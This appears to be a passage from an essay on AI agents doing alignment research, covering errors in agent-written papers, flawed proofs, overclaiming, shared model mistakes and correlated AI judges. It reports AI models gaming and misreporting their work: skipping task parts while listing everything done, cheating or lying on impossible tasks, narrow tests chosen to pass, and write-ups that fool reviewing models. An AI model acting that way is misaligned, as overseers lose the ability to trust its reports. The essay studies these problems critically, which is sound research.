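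The main subject of Alfaqeeh and colleagues is a benchmark called Into the Unknown, on which nine agents each wrote follow-up papers to 15 recent studies, mostly in physics, chemistry and related fields. A judge model first checked each paper's integrity, for instance whether its numbers matched the recorded results. Only 21 of the 135 papers passed. GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol six and Claude Opus 5.5 four. The other six agents had none, and they include Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind the ten-fault alignment study. (In that study a separate program computed the scores, so a careless write-up couldn't change them.)

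The 16% pass rate makes the papers look worse than they were, because failing a single criterion was enough to fail a paper, and some of the errors were small, such as claiming ten repetitions when the agent had run nine. The judge was GPT-6 Astra, the same model as the most successful agent. When Claude Opus 5.5 graded 30 of the papers instead, it ranked the agents' makers in the same order but passed twice as many papers. Agents wrote all the papers, so there is no human pass rate for comparison.

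The researchers checked 211 reported results by hand and found 53 without proper support. Only six of those appeared nowhere in the agent's files. The other 47 were in the files but misreported: a standard deviation reported as a mean, the result of one run reported as an average over several, or the baseline's score credited to the new method. In an alignment paper, the same kind of error could mean reporting a model's rate of harmful answers before retraining as its rate after retraining, or the reverse.

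Searching the agent's files for a suspicious number rarely exposes an unsupported result, because the number is usually there. In the hand-checked sample, a simple search accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported results. A checker has to establish which run produced the number, and an agent's paper often gives too little detail to identify it.

### Proofs that look right

Some alignment research is mathematical, such as attempts to prove that a debate between two models can help a weaker judge reach the right answer. A false proof is dangerous because people tend to stop looking for counterexamples once they think they have a theorem.

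In *Gödel Test*, Feldman and Karbasi (2025) gave GPT-5 five new problems in combinatorial optimisation, the mathematics of choosing the best set of items. They thought a strong student could solve each in a day. The model produced nearly correct proofs for three. Its proofs for the other two were wrong but "initially appeared plausible and even convincing". Feldman and Karbasi, specialists who had set the problems themselves, found the deep flaws only after examining the proofs in detail.

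GPT-5's proof for the first problem was right overall but contained loose steps. GPT-5 used an inequality that holds only under a certain condition, without stating or checking that condition. It attributed a bound to the wrong properties of the function. It also invoked a "standard mask bound", a name neither researcher had heard, although the result itself was correct.

Models have become much better at mathematics since then. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that the best model got six or seven of ten problems basically right in the second round of First Proof, a test run by mathematicians using research-level problems. The score is presumably a range because whether a proof is basically right is partly a matter of judgement.

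Machine-checked proofs remove that judgement. The author, human or model, writes the proof in a formal language, and a simple program verifies every step. In *OEIS Open* (2026), models resolved 147 of 492 formally stated open conjectures about integer sequences, at a cost of up to $50 per conjecture. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) is a harder test of 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and its other 66 attempts ended without a verified submission. Those failures were obvious without expert review, which is good for research epistemics. GPT-5's failures had looked like proofs until two experts found the flaws in them.

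A proof checker confirms only the theorem as stated. If the formal definition of honesty counts a refusal as an honest answer, the checker will still verify theorems about that definition.

### Conclusions stronger than the results

An agent can run every experiment correctly and still claim too much. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who wrote those papers to review its answers. One question, from a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about how language models' personas are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect that a model is receiving data unlike its training data. The agent had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question.

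The reviewers rejected both papers. On the second question, the agent had tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal would. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The agent gave up on all six approaches it had considered within 14 hours, with 110 hours left before its deadline.

Many alignment results have the form "we looked for something bad and didn't find it". Readers tend to assume that the search took up a reasonable part of the available time. An agent can spend as little as a tenth of that time searching, and readers may not be able to tell from the paper.

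The study covers only two papers, and its reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Some of the organisers also disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. But the organisers found little dishonesty. The agents dropped their initial, more marketable claims when the evidence went against them, and the logs contained no sign of hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents wrote overconfident papers mainly because they misjudged how much evidence a conclusion needs.

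Greenblatt, at Redwood Research, asked Claude Opus 4.5 to replicate a paper on the "reversal curse" (a model that learns "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A") and to test some further ideas. The model often skipped substantial parts of the project without mentioning this in its reports, which typically contained long lists of everything it had done, sometimes with tick marks. If he asked whether it had completed all the instructions, it immediately told him that it hadn't.

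Companies measure this tendency with impossible tasks, where any claim of success must be false. Bowkis and colleagues quote two results from spring 2026, both for models that newer ones have since overtaken. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. According to Greenblatt, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from about the same time, cheated on roughly 20% of tasks even when clearly told not to. These figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the models. They also measure the least subtle version of the problem, because the person who set the task already knows it can't be done.

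### How training on approval can hide errors

Companies train models partly on human judgements of their output. This teaches models to do good work if people judge well. But if people overlook some kinds of error, models learn to avoid the errors people notice and are not penalised for the rest. Bowkis and colleagues call this optimisation pressure.

Suppose two papers each contain ten errors, and reviewers catch 90% of visible errors and 10% of hidden ones. In the first paper, eight errors are visible and two are hidden, so reviewers catch an average of 8 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.1 = 7.4 and miss 2.6. In the second, two are visible and eight are hidden, so they catch 2.6 and miss 7.4. The second paper looks much cleaner because reviewers found fewer errors in it, but it has more errors left.

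Training on approval can still improve research. If it removes seven of the eight visible errors and leaves the two hidden ones alone, 1.9 errors survive review instead of 2.6. But reviewers find 1.1 errors instead of 7.4, and anyone who judges progress by that number will think the work has become almost seven times as reliable. The disagreement is therefore about whether training mostly removes visible errors or partly converts them into hidden ones.

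In Greenblatt's experience, models are getting better at making their work look good faster than they are getting better at doing it. When models skipped part of a task, it was usually a harder part that no program could easily check. They avoided testing a finished program from end to end and preferred narrow tests that were likely to pass. Asking a second copy of the model to review the work helped, but misleading write-ups sometimes fooled the reviewer, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told it exactly what kind of cheating to look for.

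This is one person's account of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, on tasks he describes as unusually difficult and hard to check. Some of what he reports has other explanations, such as a lack of skill or a model running out of context. Still, an AI lab employee who replied to Redwood Research's post on LessWrong objected to its mood, not to any particular claim.

The same pattern may appear in the Into the Unknown papers. The judge examined only two or three numerical claims per paper, and Claude Opus 5.5 did well on those. Alfaqeeh and colleagues then used a program to trace all the numbers back to the files. It could confirm 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers but only 14% of Opus 5.5's. Optimisation pressure would produce papers in which the numbers a judge is likely to check are right and the rest are less reliable. Into the Unknown treats this as a hypothesis, since its program fails to confirm many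 numbers that are correct.

Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that, by several measures, models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. In April 2026, Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that the behaviour he describes would be greatly reduced within a year. He expected it to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and no program can check the answer, which is true of much alignment research.

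### Mistakes that people wouldn't make

Bowkis and colleagues use the word "alien" for mistakes that don't resemble human ones, such as the file name "scheming_test.py". Reviewers may miss these mistakes even when they are easy to fix.

One agent in the sample that Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked reported that a quantum-computing method multiplied the number of operations by 1.57. The only 1.57 in its files was the recorded time, in seconds, for one step. A tired person might copy a number from the wrong row of a table, but hardly anyone would report a running time as a multiplier. The error would be hard to spot in a paper because 1.57 is a plausible multiplier.

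Agent Laboratory tends to take the first four benchmarks on a list, which differs from human error in another way. A sceptical referee asks whether the authors chose tests that favour their method, a question that works because people have motives. The agent had no motive for its choice, so its results may not look good enough to make the referee suspicious.

An advantage of alien mistakes is that people can keep a list of them. Once a team knows that agents leak information through file names, it can write a short script to check for this in every future experiment. How well this works depends on whether new models keep making the old mistakes. The list would need updating with every release, and somebody has to find each new kind of mistake before a script can check for it.

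### Errors that models find

Human-written papers also contain many errors, and models are good at finding some of them. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker from GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 published papers from ICLR, NeurIPS and the machine learning journal TMLR. They restricted it to objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and text that contradicts a table, and it flagged an average of 4.7 per paper.

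The researchers examined 316 of these flags and confirmed 263 (83%). They considered 86 of the confirmed mistakes substantive, meaning they could affect the results or mislead a reader. To estimate how many mistakes the checker misses, the researchers planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers, and the checker found 60%. If both rates hold for the whole collection, the average paper has about 6.5 objective mistakes (4.7 × 0.83 / 0.6). This estimate is rough because the confirmed flags came from papers already suspected of a serious mistake, and planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

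Some of the mistakes were serious. The human reviewer constructed a counterexample to a theorem in an ICLR 2021 paper. One invalid step in an ICLR 2020 paper undermined three of its four main theoretical results. Both papers had passed peer review and appeared before ChatGPT existed. The checker costs less than 50 cents per paper, so an alignment team could run it on every draft.

On one of the five problems that Feldman and Karbasi set, GPT-5 derived a different bound from the one they had conjectured. They checked its answer and found that it was valid and that their conjecture was false.

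Models are less reliable at catching agents' mistakes. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same evidence as their human annotators, and it accepted 19 of the 47 numbers that came from the wrong source. Their own program, which uses no language model, was stricter. It confirmed 85 numbers, of which 78 were right, but most of the numbers it couldn't confirm were also right. The program is therefore useful for confirming results but much less useful for identifying errors.

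Kirgis and colleagues reported more success at catching errors. In five cases a subordinate agent invented or misrepresented a result, and the main agent, which was told to double-check, caught all five. Separate AI reviewers also raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, including the hand-picked data. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats, so acting on the errors was a bigger problem than finding them.

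Many of Anthropic's staff think code quality has improved as well. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did nearly all the engineering without help and supplied a script to reproduce every result in the paper, which many human authors don't do. Better code should mean fewer crashes and ordinary bugs, but it does less to prevent a badly chosen denominator, which a checker limited to objective mistakes might well miss too.

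### Papers with and without model assistance

Bianchi and colleagues found an average of 3.8 mistakes per NeurIPS paper in 2021 and 5.9 in 2025. Authors took up language models during the same years, but the researchers didn't record which authors used one, so their results don't show whether those papers contain more mistakes or fewer. Other changes may have contributed to the increase. The number of papers grew enormously, reviewers had less time for each, and NeurIPS began requiring authors to include their appendices in the main file, which gave the checker more to read. Longer files aren't the whole explanation, because the increase remains when the checker reads only the first ten pages.

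The studies of autonomous agents don't settle this either, because they don't count the errors that people would have made on the same tasks. A fair comparison would randomly assign a set of alignment questions to teams with and without models, then have auditors who don't know which teams used models check the papers, logs and code. The auditors would need the logs because they might do no better than chance with the paper alone.

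*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) applies a similar design to checking. Machine learning researchers receive the same agent-written paper with 36 planted errors. One group gets help from audit agents, while another has the code but may not use AI tools. An experiment like this can measure whether models help people find errors, but not how many errors the paper would have had if people had done the research.

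## Shared framing, methods and mistakes

When many papers are written with help from the same few models, they may share wording, framing or mistakes. Wording means the phrases and rhythms that make a text sound like a chatbot wrote it. Framing means the questions people ask and the concepts that seem natural to them. A shared mistake is a false claim that appears in several papers, so that their agreement looks like confirmation. An audit of one paper, however careful, can't reveal that thirty other teams made the same choices.

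Shared wording does no harm by itself, but it can mislead readers when it introduces a concept. If every alignment paper called its results "robust", readers would not be misled. But suppose the chatbot in the invented honesty experiment sticks to its answers when users push back. A draft could call this "consistent" or "honest". If the model that helps forty teams with their drafts tends to write "honest", readers will come to think that all forty papers are about honesty, although nobody has argued that they are.

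### How training could make models alike

Companies train their models on much the same text. If most of what people have written about honest chatbots concerns sycophancy, every model will tend to bring up sycophancy first. If a popular web page contains an error, several models may learn it. Companies also train models on text that other models wrote, which would spread both habits and errors.

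Preference training, which adjusts a model to produce answers that people prefer, can then exaggerate small differences in popularity. Suppose 55% of researchers prefer experiment A and 45% prefer experiment B. If 100 researchers chose for themselves, 55 would run A and 45 would run B. A model trained only to maximise its chance of approval would propose A every time. Real training usually limits how far a model can move from where it started, so the effect should be weaker but in the same direction.

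Some evidence supports parts of this story. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 human ratings for each of several hundred answers to open-ended questions. Reward models, which stand in for human raters during training, matched these ratings less well when people rated the answers about equally good. A model trained on the reward models' scores could learn to favour one good answer over others that people like just as much. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, cite Wu and colleagues, who found that the code models write is less varied than the code they were trained on, and that the problem is worse in models with preference training.

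### Metaphors about time

The main experiment by Jiang and colleagues measured how similar language models' answers to the same prompt are. They took 100 open-ended prompts based on real chatbot users' requests, such as for a motto or a product description, and had 25 models answer each one 50 times. They turned every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together, and calculated the similarity of each pair. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. For answers from two different models, the average was between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of phone cases. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly said that time is a river.

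It is hard to tell whether 0.8 is high without something to compare it with. As a reference, the researchers used answers to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of only about 0.11, but any two sensible answers to the same request will resemble each other more than that. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, proposed a tougher comparison. They looked at answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was already 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. Some convergence is left, then, but much less than the original comparison suggested. (The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* is worded more cautiously than the one its critics quote, and describes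 the 0.11 as only a reference for the scale.)

Neither study compares the models with people, who have compared time to a river since Heraclitus and might do so as often as the models do. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect human answers, but they suspected that language models had written most of them and didn't use the results. Kim and colleagues quote the most relevant human comparison, by Wenger and Kenett, which found that models' answers to creative tasks resemble each other much more than people's do.

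How research teams phrase a question may matter as much as the average similarity of the answers. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 answers from 15 newer models asked for a metaphor for time, and 132 of them listed several metaphors instead of committing to one. The answers contained 37 different metaphors, 26 of which appeared only in those lists. Of the answers that committed to a single metaphor, 85% used the river. The honesty team was therefore right to ask for ten experiments instead of one, although forty teams that do this may still get roughly the same ten.

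Telling the models to avoid clichés, or to avoid what most models would say, reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, but didn't significantly increase the number of distinct ideas. Researchers who ask for "something unusual" may therefore get the obvious experiment less often without getting many new ones.

### Topics in the natural sciences

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Nature, 2026) is the largest study of whether AI narrows research, covering 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025. Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model to identify the papers in six natural sciences that had used AI. They placed papers in a space where similar topics are close together, drew many batches of AI papers and other papers, and measured the diameter of the region each batch covered. The AI papers covered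 a region 4.63% smaller. The pattern held in all six sciences and in more than 70% of over two hundred subfields.

The 4.63% figure is a difference between papers that use AI and papers that don't, not a measure of how much science as a whole has shrunk. Papers that use AI make up only 0.75% of the total, and they narrow the field only if researchers leave other topics to write them, rather than writing them in addition to other work. That may well happen, since scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers and receive almost five times as many citations, though some of this difference may reflect which scientists take up AI.

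Hao and colleagues found that the clustering of AI papers had almost nothing to do with a topic's original impact or funding priority, but was related to the availability of data. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found what seems to be the opposite effect when they studied AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. After its release, basic research on proteins without a known structure grew by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. The availability of data might explain this result too, since most AI methods need data and draw researchers to where it exists, while AlphaFold supplied data where there had been none and drew researchers there.

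In alignment research, benchmarks play a similar role. An agent can work for days on a fault that has a score, but it has nothing to improve if there is no score. A field that relies on agents could therefore drift towards measurable faults even if the agents' ideas varied widely, though new benchmarks that are easy to build could have the opposite effect. This is only an analogy, because Hao and colleagues left out computer science, and most of the AI papers they studied used methods older than language models.

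### The methods that agents chose

The most direct evidence from alignment comes from the 1,601 methods in the ten-fault study. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used the same basic technique, which follows a 2023 paper. They collected the target model's own non-sycophantic answers and trained it to give them consistently. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains the model to favour the better answer in each pair. Chen and colleagues call each of these cases a "method monoculture".

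The two percentages make the methods sound more alike than they were, because the categories are broad. About three quarters of the sycophancy methods also steered the target model's internal activations, usually to get better answers to train on. These additions mattered. When the researchers restricted the agents to supervised fine-tuning, the simplest way of training on examples, but let them use any data the rules allowed, the best method closed 4.5% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 26% without the restriction. The agents also switched to preference optimization around the middle of the run on jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, because it scored better.

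Human ideas did not keep the search varied for long. For jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues sorted the methods into eight families and measured their diversity by Shannon entropy, H, in bits. An entropy of H is equivalent to 2^H families used equally often, so the maximum is 3 bits. Teams whose five agents each started from a different human idea began at 1.9 bits, or about 3.7 families, while teams whose agents all started from the same one began at 1.5 bits, or 2.8 families. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and in the second half of the run every kind of team was near 0.4 bits, or 1.3 families. Teams given no human idea had the highest average final score, but their lead was smaller than the noise.

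We can't infer from this what would happen if forty separate groups used models. The agents in the experiment were likely to converge because they were copies of one model, worked from the same survey, and could see each other's results and code on a shared forum. The forum probably helped. In a single run on sycophancy without it, the best method closed 17% of the gap instead of 23%.

Using the best-known method seems sensible for a team with two days and one score to improve. Across the ten faults, the diversity of methods did not predict how well the agents did. Scores rose fastest early on, reaching about 80% of their final value in the first quarter of a run, which Chen and colleagues describe as the exploratory phase. But diversity may have had little to do with these gains, since it was only slightly higher then than later, and almost any search makes its easiest gains first.

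In two further runs, they tested novelty more directly by letting agents train a method only if a Claude model rated it as sufficiently surprising given the existing literature.

| | Novelty of the winner, ordinary run | Novelty of the winner, novelty required | Benchmarks, compared with the ordinary run | Petri audit, compared with the ordinary run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 39 | 64 | Better | Worse, and barely better than no training |
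| Power seeking | 42 | 66 | About the same | Much better |

Each fault had only one run, so the results are weak evidence about whether novelty helps on average. The power-seeking result is still worth taking seriously, because it suggests that the usual approach missed a much safer method and that the benchmark scores did not reflect this.

Convergence is also riskier for a field than for a team. If the effect of training on self-generated answers wears off with further training, almost everything the agents tried on sycophancy will fail for the same reason. As a hedge, a field would normally want a few groups working on methods that currently score worse. An agent that gets credit only for its place on a leaderboard has no reason to work on them, and neither does a doctoral student who needs a publication.

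It isn't clear that people would have been more original. On the same novelty scale, the human ideas scored 36 for sycophancy and 41 for power seeking, slightly below the agents' ordinary winners. Claude models did the rating, so they may have shared some blind spots with the agents. But the best human proposal for deception used the same core mechanism as the agents' winner and cited the same two earlier papers on training models to be consistent and less sycophantic, so both may simply have followed the literature.

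### Measuring shared mistakes

Two accurate models will agree most of the time simply because both are usually right. To find out whether they make the same mistakes, we have to subtract the agreement we would expect by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A value of 0 means that the models agree exactly as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means that they always agree. If two models are right with probabilities a and b on questions with four options, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options, then

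chance agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/3.

Suppose both are right 80% of the time. They would agree on about 65% of questions by chance (0.64 + 0.013). If they are both right on 75% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 10%, they agree on 85%, and κ = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.57.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a version of this measure that also accounts for the probability each model gives each option. They applied it to 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, comparing each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. The trend was stronger among models further trained to follow instructions, and question difficulty explained little of the trend.

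Kim and colleagues measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, pairs of models did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models and mostly nine wrong options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but accurate models from different companies also shared many.

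Newer studies find the same pattern in other subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers back-of-the-envelope numerical estimates. The average errors of different small models correlated at about 0.65, with no clear difference between models from the same family and models from different ones. Averaging many copies of one model removes its random errors but leaves the errors it shares with other models.

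Chance may be too low a bar here, because everyone is prone to some wrong answers. People who write multiple-choice questions include such answers on purpose, and a group of law students would presumably fall for the same ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares models with people. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of three models from different companies correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But the human figure comes from an earlier study, and forecast errors can correlate even when people forecast independently. If the error is the difference between the forecast and the outcome, two people who independently give a 70% chance to something that doesn't happen are both off by 70 points. To know how much of the 0.77 is due to the models, we would need human forecasts of the same questions.

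### Judges that agree

The study closest to alignment work is about models that judge other models' answers, which is what they do in an automated audit. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judges which of two answers was better and compared their verdicts with reference labels. They express the cost of shared errors as an effective number of judges. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they provide as much information about the average error rate as

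n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten judges built from five small open models had an average correlation of 0.21, so they were worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were worth 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or 1.4. Using judges from several companies hardly helped. Frontier models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, and Gemini models from Google had 0.40 among themselves.

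Some of this correlation might come from errors in the labels. Suppose that 4% of the reference labels are wrong and that two judges each misjudge 4% of the pairs, independently of each other (the numbers are invented). Both judges will disagree with nearly every wrong label, so their recorded errors will correlate at 0.46 even though their real errors don't correlate at all. Under the same assumptions, the correlation between one of these judges and a weak one that is right 65% of the time would be about 0.08. Hossain and colleagues found 0.07 between frontier and small models. They also found that flipping up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation among the ten small judges. But small judges make so many real errors that a few bad labels hardly matter, whereas bad labels could account for half the recorded errors of a judge that agrees with 92% of the labels.

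This could also explain part of the trend that Goel and colleagues and Kim and colleagues found, since the better a model is, the larger the share of its apparent errors that are really errors in the answer key. But it is unlikely to explain the whole trend. On a second dataset, about safety preferences, the three frontier judges disagreed with the labels on 29% of pairs, and their errors correlated at 0.60. Nearly a quarter of the labels would have to be wrong to produce those figures. When the question is which of two replies is safer, though, a "wrong" label may only mean that the models and the human raters had different standards. In that case the models would share a framing rather than a mistake, and we can't tell which from the numbers alone.

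The evidence on whether preference training causes the shared errors is mixed. The stronger trend among instruction-tuned models suggests that it might. But when Hossain and colleagues gave three small models extra preference training, the average correlation between their errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. The test was small, and shared training data remains a plausible explanation.

The main practical problem for alignment researchers is that a judge can miss faults it shares with the model it is judging. Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges they tested gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. In the ten-fault study, Claude models designed the fixes and also served as the auditor and the judge in the Petri audits of the small target models. If they all miss the same forms of deception, a fix that leaves only those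 forms in place will pass.

A panel can become more independent without becoming more accurate. Adding five small judges to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority vote of all eleven was right on 91.5% of pairs, against 93.3% for the GPT, Claude and Grok models alone. The small judges make mistakes on different pairs partly because they make so many. Checks that don't depend on a model's judgment, such as rerunning the experiment or having people label a sample of the cases, are a more promising source of independence.

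Similarity also affects weak-to-strong supervision. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, Goel and colleagues found that the stronger student model gained more when its mistakes differed from those of its weaker teacher. This makes sense, because a teacher that makes the same mistakes as the student can correct fewer of them.

Agents working as a team can also pass mistakes to each other directly. Chen and colleagues let their agents extend code that a teammate had posted, which saves work. But if an agent in the honesty experiment posted a grading script that divides by 400, its teammates would have little reason to write another, and their agreement on 12% would not confirm that figure.

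### A small field with common benchmarks

Alignment research could have a narrow framing for reasons that predate ChatGPT and have nothing to do with language models. The field is small, and many of its researchers read the same forums. Outside AI companies, a handful of funders pay for a large part of the work, so one funder's list of preferred topics can shape dozens of proposals.

Shared benchmarks are probably as important as any of them. In the ten-fault study, every deception score the agents tried to improve came from parts of a single benchmark, MASK, which defines lying as contradicting what the model believes. MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text-adventure games, provided tests for both power seeking and reward hacking. People, not the agents, chose these benchmarks. Any researcher or agent who then uses MASK to work on "deception" will mostly be studying whether a model contradicts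 its own beliefs under pressure.

Models may strengthen these tendencies more than they create new ones. A model trained on the field's papers will tend to suggest the field's usual questions, so a newcomer who might once have asked a naive question gets a conventional one instead. But the model was also trained on a great deal of psychology, law and accounting that most alignment researchers have not read. If someone asks how auditors detect misleading omissions, the answer may lead them to a test of honesty that researchers in the field would otherwise have missed. Whether models narrow or broaden the field therefore depends partly on what people ask them, so it is hard to judge from the models' default answers.

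### What a test on alignment papers would have to show

An experiment could separate these causes. Suppose eighty alignment researchers each design a study of the same question, such as whether a training method makes a chatbot more honest, and are randomly assigned to work with or without access to a language model. People who don't know which group a design came from then sort the designs by what they would measure. They should ignore the wording, since polished prose could make different designs look alike. Embeddings would be a poor substitute for reading the designs, for the reasons Schaeffer and colleagues give.

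The result would be an effective number of designs in each group, calculated from the entropy as in the jailbreak example. If thirty of forty designs test whether a chatbot sticks to trivia and the other ten are split evenly among five other tests, the effective number is 2.6. If the forty are spread evenly over all six tests, it is 6. A lower number in the group with models would be evidence that models narrow the framing, because random assignment would have made the groups similar in their funders, benchmarks and friends. Rating the designs for quality would also be useful, because each person might well produce a better design with a model while the group as a whole covers less ground. In that case, nobody would notice the narrowing from their own work.

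Published papers are harder to use as evidence, because a detector of AI-written text can't show whether a model suggested the experiment. A fall in the variety of topics after 2022 could also reflect a popular new benchmark or a funder's change of priorities. The evidence that models caused the narrowing would be stronger if the narrowing were larger among researchers who say they use models for ideas, appeared in topics without a common benchmark, and began only after ChatGPT's release.

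None of the studies above ran such a test on alignment research, and it is unclear whether anyone has. They covered chatbots' answers, exam questions, papers in the natural sciences, and agents working from one model and one leaderboard. The evidence that models share mistakes is fairly strong, even if label errors inflate some of the numbers. It is plausible that models have already narrowed the questions alignment researchers ask, but so far that claim rests mostly on analogy.

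## Who vouches for model-written text

If a reader asked the forty invented teams why their papers call a stubborn chatbot "honest", some might admit that the word was in a model's draft and that they never thought about it. The word would have spread through the field without anyone believing it was the right one. Unlike a subtle error, the claim could well be true, but the reader can't find anyone who believes it and can explain why.

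### The argument from testimony

TsviBT (2025) argues in *LLM-generated text is not testimony* that people shouldn't share model-written text as if a person had written it, and that readers would do better not to read it that way. The reasoning is that when people exchange words, they care about the thinking behind the words at least as much as the words themselves. As of 2025, text from a language model has no such thinking behind it, so it can't play the same part in communication as a person's words.

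An obvious objection to the first step is that identical texts must affect a reader the same way, whatever their authors were thinking. TsviBT answers that readers do more with a text than read it. They remember who has been right about what, and trust people accordingly. They ask follow-up questions, such as which possibilities the writer considered and dropped. They also trace claims to their source. If Bob and Carol both speak badly of Alice, but both are relying on Eve, there is only one witness. Anyone weighing ten overlapping studies of the honesty method faces the same problem, and it gets harder if the authors can't say where their claims came from.

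Whether a model wrote a text matters less when readers can check its claims. One commenter on the post compared a 2,000-digit number that disproves a famous conjecture with a collection of Vietnam veterans' accounts of abuses they had seen. If a model had produced them, the number would be just as valuable, because anyone can check it, but the accounts would be worthless. Most alignment papers contain both kinds of claim. Readers can rerun the code, but they have to trust that somebody "read 200 transcripts and noticed nothing unusual".

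The second step is the most disputed. Commenters pointed out that GPT-5, when given a hard scientific task, looks things up, runs code and corrects itself, which seems like thinking. TsviBT replied that what matters is the deeper thinking that produces new concepts. That position was easier to defend in 2025 than it is now that agents have spent days testing their own alignment methods. But the argument doesn't need the second step. TsviBT partly acknowledges this by adding that even if models have minds, their text is still not *your* testimony.

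LessWrong's moderators based their current rule on this weaker premise, arguing in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* that it is enough that someone else produced the text. People usually object to plagiarism because it steals credit, but it also misinforms readers about what the supposed author believes. If a reader asks why you are so confident of a claim, and you reread it and find that you aren't, the sentence has misled them even if the claim is true. A commenter on TsviBT's post thought nearly the same objection would apply to hiring a ghostwriter, but that this was never a problem before because ghostwriters cost so much more.

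The weaker premise is only that the named author *may* not hold the belief. A person can read a model's sentence, think it over and come to agree with it. Lawfare, a site about law and security, calls this "adopting" the words, meaning knowingly presenting them as one's own. Pennock (2024) similarly thinks that authorship in science is less about writing a paper than about authorising it as a fair representation of the evidence.

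People can easily believe they have adopted a text when they have only read it. As a useful test, TsviBT suggests that thinking about a text improves it only if you would change it when you found something wrong. The three researchers on the honesty paper read the sentence "These results suggest that honesty generalises across domains" and didn't object, but they weren't looking for reasons to cut it.

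Even expert witnesses make this mistake. Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025) describes how Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor, submitted a declaration to a court on the dangers of AI and deepfakes. He had drafted it with a language model, and it cited two articles that don't exist and misattributed a third. The court excluded his testimony because the errors undermined his credibility, and it reminded the lawyers of their "personal, nondelegable responsibility" for the accuracy of what they file.

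### Four cases

The easiest case is a draft that the author dictates and a model tidies. When Neel Nanda talks through a post, has Gemini clean it up and then edits the result, the post expresses beliefs he already held, and he could presumably answer questions about any sentence with ease. TsviBT might still regret the loss of Nanda's original word choices, since word choices show how a person thinks, but readers aren't misled about what Nanda believes.

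A model edit that adds qualifiers looks more innocent but is often worse. Suppose a researcher on the honesty team writes, "The training did not make the chatbot more honest," and a model changes this to "The training may not have substantially improved the chatbot's honesty." She was sure of her result, but the edit makes her appear unsure, so someone combining it with other results will give it too little weight. The moderators warn that model editing often changes meaning in this way, and that authors miss the changes because they skim over the typical model style. A detector of model-written text would probably give the edited paper a low score, since she wrote nearly all of it.

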